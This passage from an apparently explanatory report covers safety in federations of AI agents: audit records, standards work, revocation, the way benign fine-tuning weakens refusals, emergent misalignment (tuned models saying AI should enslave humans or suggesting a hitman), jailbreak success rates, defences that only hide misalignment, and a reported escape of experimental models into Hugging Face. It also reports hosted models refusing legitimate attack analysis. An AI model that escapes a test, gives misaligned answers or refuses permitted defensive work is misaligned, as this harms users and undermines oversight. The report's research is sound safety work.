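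Their draft would have each party record its own part. The user's software records requests and approvals, the agent records its decisions and what it delegated, and the outside service records what it carried out. The messages carry a shared identifier so that an auditor can later put the records in order. An agent's own log is useful but cannot prove the agent's conduct to a third party, since the operator could have edited it. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore separate the record store from the agent and add two optional safeguards: signed evidence of where a record came from, and a public log that makes it hard to deny later that the record existed. They also allow a less demanding arrangement in which the agents keep copies of each other's records, which requires more trust in the operators. In the example, the hospital and the city would each hold a copy, and a discrepancy would at least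 show that one of them had changed something.

With a universal assistant, one provider would hold the whole record. Outsiders would have to trust the provider that it was complete, unless the provider adopted similar safeguards.

### Who writes the standards

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit home for shared software projects, now hosts both agent protocols. Google created A2A and handed it over in June 2025. Anthropic created MCP and gave it in December 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation that Anthropic set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. No company can now rewrite either protocol alone, although people from companies that sell agents still do most of the work.

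The US government has chosen to encourage this industry-led process. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a programme with three parts: industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, community-maintained open-source protocols, and research on the security and identity of agents. The research is the part most relevant to safety. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* presents it as a way to increase trust and adoption, and imposes no duties on anyone who runs an agent.

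Engineers at the IETF agreed that they had a problem but not on what to do about it. The Vienna session was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF holds to decide whether a topic deserves a working group. The attendance list has 368 names. The proposers, from companies including Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, wanted to standardise a layer to track long interactions among several agents in text, sound and video, and a framework showing how existing standards fit around it.

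A show of hands at the end was not binding, but the numbers are informative. The IETF's minutes record these results, among others:

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Should a working group form with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
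| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

People rejected the charter's scope by three to one, then voted by the same margin to form a group with that charter. Many of them probably wanted the group to form and to fix the scope afterwards. Laurent Ciavaglia, one of the proposers, also warned against reading "is it correct" as "is it complete". The last two rows are less encouraging, because more than three times as many people offered to write or review specifications as to build anything from them.

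Critics in the room thought the proposal was too big or belonged elsewhere. Brian Trammell wanted the smallest set of features that agents need and other programs lack. Richard Barnes suspected that the application should handle pausing and resuming a conversation, and Santosh Pallagatti asked why people who already used MCP and A2A at scale would rebuild on something new. Grace Rachmany suggested that what the proposers called fragmentation might just be early experimentation. If so, adopting a standard too soon could entrench poor designs, though waiting also lets each large company's conventions become harder to change.

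Work since then has been split into smaller efforts. The discovery group received its charter in October. Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, had requested a session on audit records in May, arguing that existing logs and permission systems each capture part of an interaction but cannot show across organisations who started an action and under what authority. The IETF declined that request on 6 July, but the topic got a session in San Francisco in November. The agenda set aside time for cases from ordinary users, company cloud systems and recorded conversations, followed by discussion of a possible charter. Flanagan, who followed the meeting, says that identifying agents was a recurring theme and that most of the underlying problems are decades old.

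In December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, which makes software for shared documents, published a joint letter, *Interoperable Context* (2026). They commit to supporting standards that let customers move instructions, documents and reusable skills between agents, and to developing new standards where none exist. This would make it easier for a city that rents a hosted model to change provider. But the companies set no dates, and they accept that conversation histories, memories and personalisation may stay private within one platform, and that providers may need to protect information about their models and systems. Privacy is a good reason to keep a patient's conversations out of a shared format, but an investigator would need some of those histories to reconstruct an accident, and other members would need some of the model information to understand the systems they deal with.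 The letter is about customers' choice, and the signatories don't present it as a safety measure.

### What is missing for safety

Even if every current effort succeeded, members of a federation would still lack several things they need to keep one another safe, including a lasting record of who is responsible for an agent. At the Vienna session, Naveed Ihsanullah objected that the draft charter promised auditability but relied on credentials that work only while the software is running. After sessions end and credentials expire, an audit is of little use if nobody can identify who was responsible.

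Suppose the vehicle arrives without oxygen and the family complains in March. By then the city has moved its dispatch service to a contractor and deleted the old agent. The hospital has a valid signature from "dispatch agent 7", but the name can no longer be traced to anybody. A register would solve this if it linked each agent to a legal entity, with dates, and kept the record after the agent was deleted. Thomas Hardjono asked in Vienna whether the framework would cover ownership for purposes of legal liability, and said the American Bar Association was interested.

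Such a register poses a privacy risk. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, but warns that stable identifiers could let separate services piece together what a person was trying to do. A list of airline websites someone visited reveals much less than an instruction to find a flight that suits their medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer's knowledge. Flanagan also notes that a service can often verify an agent's authority without learning which person granted it. A federation could therefore register the responsible organisation but not the nurse or the patient.

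Revocation across organisations is also weak. The IETF recorded Pamela Dingle's objection that "starting a session is easy, revoking it is hard", especially if the agent is no longer available. If the city discovers that its dispatch agent is leaking addresses, it can stop issuing identity credentials immediately. But the agent may still hold tokens from any of the other 199 members, each valid until it expires or its issuer cancels it. Some of those members' agents may have passed work to other agents under new tokens that the city has never seen.

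Shorter lifetimes limit the damage a stolen token can do. Cutting the lifetime from an hour to five minutes leaves a thief at most five minutes to use the token, but an agent in constant use would then have to renew 288 times a day instead of 24. OAuth's developers are also standardising status lists, which an issuer publishes so that others can check whether a token is still good. These lists help if everyone consults them often, though cancelling a token does not recall a vehicle that is already on its way.

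No step in the exchange proves which model is running. A2A deliberately treats an agent as a closed box, and the card has a field for the agent's version but none for the model or its weights. Suppose the co-operative has accepted the broadcaster's test for dosage errors, and on Sunday the broadcaster switches to a cheaper base model. The address, card and credential can all stay the same, even though the test result applies only to the system with the old model.

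*Remote attestation* could help. A special chip measures the software a computer has loaded and signs the result, which others can compare with an expected value. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose it as optional evidence about the system that produced an audit record. If the measurement also covered the weights, it could show that a member was running exactly the file the testers had examined. It would also have to cover the system prompt and the filters. With a hosted model, only the provider could supply this evidence, and the Interoperable Context letter already allows providers to withhold such details.

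There is no common incident signal either. An A2A task can be marked "failed", but that status describes only one job. The broadcaster has no standard way to announce that its agent has halved some doses since Tuesday and that every member should recheck earlier translations. A usable warning would identify the affected agent and version, the period, the severity and the action requested. It would also need an authorised sender, because otherwise anyone could shut down a rival with a false alarm. Warnings are needed most when attacks spread from one agent to another, because members then have little time to check with each other. The Vienna draft charter excluded the "behavioral security" of agents entirely. Altanai Bisht objected that a protocol should at least carry audit signals that let applications detect misuse such as fake calls.

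Many of these functions would also need agreed terms. A warning marked "severe" is of little use if one member uses the word only for deaths and another uses it for lost bookings. "Tested" and "approved by a human" need definitions too, since human approval could mean that a pharmacist checked the dose or that somebody clicked a button. The W3C Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, which works under the main standards body for the web, has a draft charter on shared descriptions of identity, delegation, capability and intent. Much remains to be defined, and several speakers in Vienna complained that nobody had defined "agent". General vocabularies will probably not be enough for the example, where doctors and dispatchers would have to write their own definition of "urgent".

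Engineers could build most of the missing functions from existing parts, such as signatures, attestation and public logs. It is harder to get many organisations to adopt the same version and keep paying for it. Cullen Jennings, one of the presenters in Vienna, went further and said that some uses of agents may not be possible with reasonable security today.

### Why a signal cannot make a member act

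Suppose the federation adds all of these functions, and at three o'clock the broadcaster sends a signed warning about its doses. The protocol can show who sent the warning and that nobody altered it, and the hospital's software can return a receipt. Acting on the warning is expensive, because someone must hold back discharges, telephone families and have a pharmacist recheck three days of instructions. The messages all remain valid even if the hospital's manager decides to leave this work until Monday.

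A standard can say that software "must" stop when it receives a warning, but this binds only those who choose to comply. Other members can test whether an agent returns the receipt, because they receive it, but they cannot see from outside whether anyone at the hospital has opened the patients' files. Email authentication has the same limit, since a domain's owner can ask others to reject forged messages, but the operator of each receiving server decides whether to do so. Kühlewind and Birkholz leave enforcement during an interaction out of their architecture and aim to prove afterwards what happened.

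Protocols come closest to forcing action when the safe result happens by default. Suppose every agent needs a pass from the federation that lasts one hour. To remove a faulty agent, the federation stops renewing its pass, and within the hour the other members' software rejects it without any manager having to decide. This is stronger than a warning, which fails if the recipient ignores it.

The scheme still works only if members' software checks the pass. Two members who find the faulty agent convenient can give it their own credentials and keep dealing with it. A breakdown at the office that issues passes could also halt every member's agents within an hour, including the one arranging the patient's transport, so the federation would have its own central point of failure. And because a pass controls only whom an agent can deal with, the broadcaster's agent could lose its pass and still give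 wrong doses to the broadcaster's own users.

The provider of a universal assistant doesn't have this problem within its own service, because it runs both ends of every exchange and can stop the faulty function itself. In a federation, the agreement the members signed has to impose the duty to act and some penalty for ignoring it. The protocol can then supply proof that the hospital received the warning at three o'clock, which makes it harder for the manager to claim later that nobody knew.

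## Are community-tuned models safer or less safe for the people who use them?

In the invented federation, the broadcaster's tuned model will probably translate better than a general one. It may also be more likely to explain how to build a bomb, although nothing in the broadcaster's archive is about bombs. Researchers have measured gains and losses of this kind, and the balance between them depends on the tuning method, the base model and the language.

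### Ways to shape a model

The cheapest way for a community to adapt a model is to give it written rules at run time, in a system prompt. A community can also supply documents for the model to look up, such as a city's parking rules. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites evidence that looked-up documents can change how safely a model behaves.

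Supervised tuning uses example requests paired with the answers the community wants. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those answers more probable, by minimising the sum of −log p(answer | request) over all the examples. An answer with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so making the unlikely answers more probable can reduce the sum most.

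In preference training, people compare several answers to the same request and pick the best, and training then makes the model more likely to give similar answers. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model makes the comparisons by following written principles, so a community can supply a list of principles instead of making thousands of individual judgements itself.

An adapter stores the result of either kind of training compactly. In LoRA, the most common form, training leaves a layer's weight matrix W fixed and adjusts two narrow matrices, A and B. The layer then uses W + (α/r)BA, where r is the width of the narrow matrices and α scales the adapter's effect. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 32, its adapter has 262,144, or 1.6% as many.

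| Method | What the community supplies | Who must hold the base model's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules at run time | Instructions and documents | Only the host |
| Supervised tuning | Requests with good answers | Whoever runs the training: the community, or a host that offers tuning |
| Preference training | Choices between answers, or principles | The same |
| Adapter | Either kind of training data | Whoever trains and runs the model; the community may keep just the adapter file |

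### Letting the public write the rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's experiment with publicly drafted principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules on the online platform Polis and voted on each other's, casting 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and nonsense, which left 275 statements.

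Huang and colleagues wanted rules that every camp could accept, so they scored each statement on its support in different groups rather than simply counting votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups and estimated the probability that a random member of each would agree with a statement. The statement's score was the product of the two probabilities. If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree, the score is 0.475. If 87% of both agree, it is 0.757. The cut-off was about 0.723, so only the second statement would qualify.

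Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their principles, one with the public's and one with Anthropic's. About half of the concepts in the two sets of principles overlapped, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The public model was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested and scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%). Human raters found a 22-point difference on harm, which was barely statistically significant. It is unclear which model did better, because Huang and colleagues label the score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another. They also had no direct way to measure how closely either model followed its principles.

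This shows that a public can write workable rules without making a model less capable. It doesn't test local rules, because one national sample wrote a single list. Taiwan came closer to testing them in 2023, when, according to Tang, assemblies in Taipei and Tainan produced different rules for models. The two cities evidently wanted different things, but writing different rules is only the first step towards a model that serves each city better.

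Preference training can also miss local values when models offer too narrow a range of answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people, using representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as a plea for comfort after a loss, and chose among four answers to each, some reflecting religious or traditional values and some secular ones. Opinions varied widely within every country. The study also gave the same requests to 21 leading models. Their answers in English matched only 41% of people's preferences, and nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression.

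People cannot express a different preference if all the candidate answers lean the same way. A community that asked its members to choose among four ordinary model answers would usually offer them nothing traditional. Zhang and colleagues fixed much of this with a single instruction that asked one model to write four answers representing diverse values, which raised the share of answer sets with a traditional option from 15% to 60%. Models then learned the missing values better with every tuning method the researchers tried, and also with written instructions derived from the data. The researchers used the technique to collect Community Alignment, a public set of 233,319 comparisons from the five countries. Their results also help to interpret Tang's chart of cultural distance, because the models could express other values when asked but did not do so by default.

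### The safety gap between languages

Having the public write a model's rules mostly improves how well the model fits people's values. The safety argument for local tuning is that general models are less safe in some languages than in English.

National AI safety institutes and similar government bodies jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and *jailbreaking*, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. People who knew each language judged whether the answers were acceptable.

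Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models did worst on jailbreaking, where at least one of them gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in other languages. In several languages, they gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions.

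Low accuracy and low safety often appeared together. When a tester asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent, one answer drifted into English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. That answer leaked no private information, but nobody could rely on a model that responds this way for advice about medicines.

These models are old. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) dates the exercise to February 2025 and finds no joint exercise by the institutes' network published after July of that year. A smaller, more recent test found a similar pattern. For *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), researchers put 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in six languages. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog were unsafe. With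 only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as 4%, so the gap may be smaller than measured.

Such a gap gives a community a reason to improve its model, but tuning on more local text may not close it. *BYOL* ("bring your own language", 2026) describes a way to add a language with little training data to a model. Its developers merge the adapted model's weights with the original's, which helps preserve the original's behaviour on bias and toxicity in English. They don't expect merging to guarantee safety in the new language, and they call for communities to write their own safety examples.

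### How harmless tuning weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed how easily well-meant tuning can damage safeguards. They used OpenAI's own service to tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers, and tested the model on 330 harmful instructions before and after. The share of answers rated most harmful rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Tuning on a similar collection called Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. For the open-weight Llama 2, tuning on Alpaca raised it from 0.3% to 16.1%. OpenAI held the weights of GPT-3.5 throughout, so hosting alone didn't prevent the loss.

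Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that tunes a chatbot for high-school students and trusts the original model's safeguards. Its staff would see better lessons and have no reason to suspect that anything else had changed.

The problem persists in newer models but is less uniform than the early results suggested. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how often 357 small models complied with 440 harmful requests. Nearly all the models had been tuned with adapters. The training data was 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs, in English or translated into one of eight other languages. After tuning in Portuguese, one version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A very small Qwen model mostly became less compliant, but it also complied less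 with harmless requests, so it may just have got worse at everything.

The strength of the adapter made a large difference. These are the results for the smallest Gemma model, tested in English:

| Language of the harmless tuning data | Compliance before tuning | After tuning, α/r = 2 | After tuning, α/r = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.2% | 44.1% | 65.5% |
| Portuguese | 30.2% | 36.8% | 72.0% |
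| Hindi | 30.2% | 44.8% | 76.8% |

A community could not detect these changes in safety by checking whether the model still worked, because changes in general ability did not reliably track them. Testing only in English would not be enough either. In about two-thirds of cases, tuning and testing a model in the same non-English language raised compliance more than tuning and testing it in English did.

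*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) also found that adapters and similar methods can preserve, worsen or improve safety. Of the base models compared, only Gemma became significantly less safe on average. A review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes experiments that closely match the broadcaster's situation. Teaching a model a new language, or even an invented one, weakened its safeguards although the data was harmless.

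### Why refusals break so easily

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A base model learns about dangerous subjects from its training text. Later safety training teaches the model to connect its internal representation of a harmful request to a refusal, but doesn't remove that knowledge. The connection depends on a small part of the network near the output, and ordinary tuning disturbs it.

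In experiments by Guo and colleagues, models that had refused nearly every harmful request complied with up to 85.7% of them after training on only 100 harmless examples. Accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In the final layer, sensitivity to small changes in the weights rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions.

Guo and colleagues found that tuning a model on randomly picked examples damaged its safety about as much as tuning it on examples chosen because they conflicted least with safety. This is evidence against an earlier theory that blamed the damage on a few unusual examples that pulled against the safety training, which a community could have found and deleted. Inside the tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying started earlier and ended up stronger. When they copied internal activity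 between the safe and the tuned model, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

The explanation does not cover everything Hawkins and colleagues found. Tuning in English usually moved a model's internal representations furthest, yet often changed its refusals least. Small movements made Llama models more compliant but made the larger Gemma and Qwen models refuse more. A community therefore can't predict the effect on refusals from how little it has changed the model.

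### Protecting refusals during tuning

If the knowledge is intact and only the connection is damaged, repair should take little effort. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with a few safety examples, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. Even without further training, a fixed refusal-style opening phrase cut the rate of harmful compliance by 50%.

Mixing safety examples into the tuning data also helps, but less completely. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca data, the rate of the worst answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%, and the model remained far less safe than before tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025) reports better results for Llama 2 tuned on medical research questions. As the number of safety examples rose from 100 to 1,000, one harmfulness score fell from 26.0 to 15.2, while the score on the medical task rose slightly, from 69.4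 to 71.2. For the hospital co-operative, a few hundred such examples would be an inexpensive precaution, and they should be in the language that patients use.

Adapters offer some protection because they restrict how the weights can change. Guo and colleagues found that this works with small amounts of data but weakens with larger amounts. A separate filter can block harmful answers however the weights have changed, but it shares the model's weakness in languages other than English. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites sharp drops in accuracy when filters built around English were given prompts adapted to African languages.

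All these measures assume that the community isn't trying to remove the safeguards.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In *emergent misalignment*, training on one narrow task makes a model give harmful answers to innocent questions about other subjects. A model that only refuses less, by contrast, still mostly gives harmful answers when someone asks for them. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an unannounced security flaw. When asked general questions, the tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or suggested that someone tired of their husband hire a hitman. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, compared with 0% before tuning. The figure for the newer GPT-4.1 was about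 50%.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not show this effect, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than their content. A community is unlikely to train on sabotaged code, but other researchers have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and subtly wrong legal advice. A housing association that tuned a model on years of careless replies to tenants might face a greater risk than a broadcaster that used an archive of edited news.

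Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory, which *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports, is that the base model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and the training data strengthens one of these. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, the change spreads because behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution in training than behaving badly in only one area, though a model can learn to do the latter. Experts surveyed beforehand had not predicted the effect.

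This kind of misalignment is also less common than the first reports implied. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open-weight models on flawed code, each twice with different random seeds. Only two became misaligned both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that Betley's team originally measured a misalignment rate of 6%, not 20%, on a longer list of questions fixed in advance. Most communities will tune much smaller models, which is somewhat reassuring, but flawed code may be a weak trigger. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%.

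Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the training early. In five of the seven runs that went wrong, a version saved before the misalignment appeared had learned at least 90% of the task. In the other two, stopping in time meant learning only 75% and 87% of it. Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping early would work, because the model they followed kept improving at its task after the misalignment had begun. The two findings are compatible, because stopping early can still work if a community accepts a slightly less skilled model, saves versions during training and tests each one.

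Other defences also reduce the effect without ending it. Steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity towards honesty while it runs, cut the 40.7% figure in the financial experiment to between 20.8% and 24.2%. "Inoculation" rewrites the training data so that the bad behaviour looks as if it was requested. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which it lowered the rate from about 20% to 3%, although targeted prompts could bring much of the behaviour back.

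Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that some defences only hide misalignment, producing models that pass the usual tests but misbehave in particular contexts. They also found that, across eight open-weight models and 13 sets of training data, models with nearly the same total rate of misalignment misbehaved in very different ways, so one overall score is a poor guide. A hospital, for example, would care a lot whether its model had become abusive or had started to invent facts.

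### What existing community models have published

Public bodies already build models for particular countries and regions. In September 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a base model trained from scratch on text in more than a thousand languages. Its developers published the training data and methods along with the weights, and their technical report includes results on standard tests of toxicity, social bias and compliance with harmful requests. Few communities could afford to train such a model, but they could start from Apertus and know how it was made. The published results apply only to the version its developers tested, so a canton that tuned Apertus on its own records would need to rerun the tests.

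AI Singapore, a national programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Many are tuned from open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. The safety section of AI Singapore's public evaluation suite, SEA-HELM, mainly tests whether a model can recognise toxic text, which is a different skill from refusing harmful requests. According to the documentation for several SEA-LION releases, the models have not been aligned for safety, and developers should do their own safety tuning. Developers now have better tools for this, including *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a safety benchmark built for the region's languages and cultures.

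Under SEA-LION's warning, whoever deploys the model is responsible for the safety work. The deployer is often a school or small firm that chose a ready-made regional model because it had no AI specialists on staff.

### What a small community could afford to test

For the basic test, the community gives the model the same prompts before and after tuning, in English and in its own language, and compares the responses. It doesn't have to write every prompt itself, because the safety institutes have published their multilingual prompts, and Hawkins and colleagues have released theirs in nine languages.

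If the broadcaster tests two versions of the model in two languages with 100 harmful requests, each run produces 400 answers. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that tuning also makes safety results less consistent, so one run isn't enough. Three runs produce 1,200 answers. Reading them at two minutes each takes 40 hours, which costs $1,600 at $40 an hour, or about 3% of the $50,000 a year assumed earlier for each member.

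Using another model as the judge would be cheaper but less reliable. In the institutes' exercise, the model's ratings differed from human ratings on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, often because it accepted answers that gave a warning followed by harmful advice. The broadcaster could use a model to sort the answers and have a person read every doubtful one and a random sample of the rest.

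A few additions to the test would take little extra work. Some prompts should mix languages, as many bilingual people do in ordinary conversation. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites a study in which mixed-language prompts got past GPT-4's safeguards 40% of the time. Fifty harmless questions that sound dangerous would show whether a model has begun to refuse too much. A few dozen open questions about money, family and power, topics far from the training data, would give some chance of noticing emergent misalignment.

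A test of 100 prompts will probably reveal a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 15%, but reliably detecting a rise from 5% to 8% takes about 1,000 prompts for each version. A small community can't rule out hidden triggers, because nobody can try every context. It also can't run expert tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons. For those checks, it has to rely on the base model's developer or on other members, even though its own tuning may have changed the results.

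The broadcaster should spend the most on the task it knows best. It could have a pharmacist who speaks the language check 200 translated medicine instructions. Even if all 200 are correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, a hospital that sends out ten translations a day would give a patient a wrong instruction about once a week, so the pharmacist would need to keep checking translations after the model passes.

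## Does having many systems stop one fault from reaching everyone?

If the broadcaster's tests miss a fault in its translation model, members that use other systems may still avoid it. This is a common argument for having many AI systems. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) was written by an employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models. It compares reliance on a few closed laboratories to a blight that spread through US corn and to the 2024 outage caused by the security firm CrowdStrike. It cites an estimate that three providers account for about 88% of US businesses' use of AI models through software interfaces, so a flaw at one of them would affect everything built on that provider's models.

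The corn blight of 1970 complicates the case for a federation. Thousands of farmers owned the fields separately and bought seed from competing companies, but most of the hybrids had the same genetic weakness.

### A calculation with five systems

Suppose five systems each fail on 10% of requests, and their failures are independent, so one system's failure doesn't make another's more likely. If all five receive the same request, such as a translation, the probability that all of them fail is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and the probability that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

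Now suppose that half of each system's failures come from a shared cause that hits all five at once, such as an error in a common base model. The shared cause occurs in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each system fails independently with probability q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 0.053. All five now fail together in about 5% of cases, which is 5,000 times as often as before. At least one fails in 1 − 0.95(1 − q)⁵ of cases, or about 27.5%, down from 41% because more of the failures occur in the same cases.

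| | One system for everyone | Five independent systems | Five systems, half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every system fails | 10% | 0.001% | 5% |
| At least three of the five fail | – | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| At least one system fails | 10% | 41% | 27.5% |
| Average share of users affected | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last row assumes that each of the five systems serves a fifth of the users. Variety spreads failures out, so that they often affect some users but rarely affect all of them at once, but it doesn't reduce the average amount of failure.

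### Harm that needs every system to fail, and harm that needs only one

Variety protects people when harm occurs only if every system fails. If the broadcaster's agent breaks down, for example, the hospital can send the medicine instructions to another translator. Something similar happened in July 2026, after experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. According to the World Economic Forum article, leading hosted models refused to help the company's staff analyse the attack because their safeguards treated the work as hacking. The staff needed only one model that would do the work, and they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model.

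When one failure is enough to cause harm, using several different systems increases the risk. An attacker refused by the hosted models can turn to the open-weight one. If five independent systems each have a 10% chance of giving dangerous instructions, someone who asks all five has a 41% chance of getting them. Similarly, if five members each hold a copy of a patient's address, an intruder only has to get into the weakest system to find it.

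A task that depends on several systems also has more places to fail. The Friday afternoon discharge needs the hospital's, the city's and the broadcaster's agents all to work. If each fails independently in 10% of cases, something goes wrong in about 27% of discharges. Connections between the agents can add further faults, such as the misunderstanding over "urgent". Reid and colleagues warn that some failures emerge from interactions between agents and that no single organisation can control them.

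The federation can partly choose which kind of harm it faces. Suppose two independent systems translate every medicine instruction. If the hospital uses whichever translation arrives first, one error can hurt a patient. If it waits for the two translations to agree, a wrong instruction gets through only when both systems make the same mistake. But if each system is wrong 10% of the time, at least one translation would be wrong in 19% of cases, so staff would have to resolve many disagreements.

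### How often language models fail together

Language models' errors are far from independent. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 models on two collections of multiple-choice questions and a task of rating job applicants. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one collection, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In the other collection, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

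Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The models that members most want to use may therefore be the least independent.

Matching wrong answers don't reveal how often two models are wrong at the same time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a broader measure called CAPA:

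CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The score corrects for chance because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions. A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy, and higher scores mean their mistakes overlap more. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, and a preliminary analysis suggested that switching to a different architecture may not be enough to reverse it.

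They also found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. A federation that lets one member's model grade another's safety test should therefore check how similar the two models are.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also found that different models were often wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With a φ of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

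A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models were equally accurate but made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. However, the answer counted as correct in this test was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and people disagreed on many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

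Models also failed together in mathematics, where answers are clearer. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. The true rate could plausibly be from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a failure by every model.

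In a smaller test of 15 models on mixed subjects, Chen measured an average correlation of 0.46 between two models' failures. The correlation in the five-system example is 0.47, so the assumption that half of the failures have a shared cause is fairly realistic for questions of this kind. Chen also proved that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often all the models in a group fail together. A statistical model based on the pairs predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2.1% of the mathematics problems, less than half the observed rate.

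All these tests measure wrong answers. They say little about outages, where separate computers and suppliers should give more protection.

### When everyone makes the sensible choice

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that an unexpected event will make them all fail at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens.

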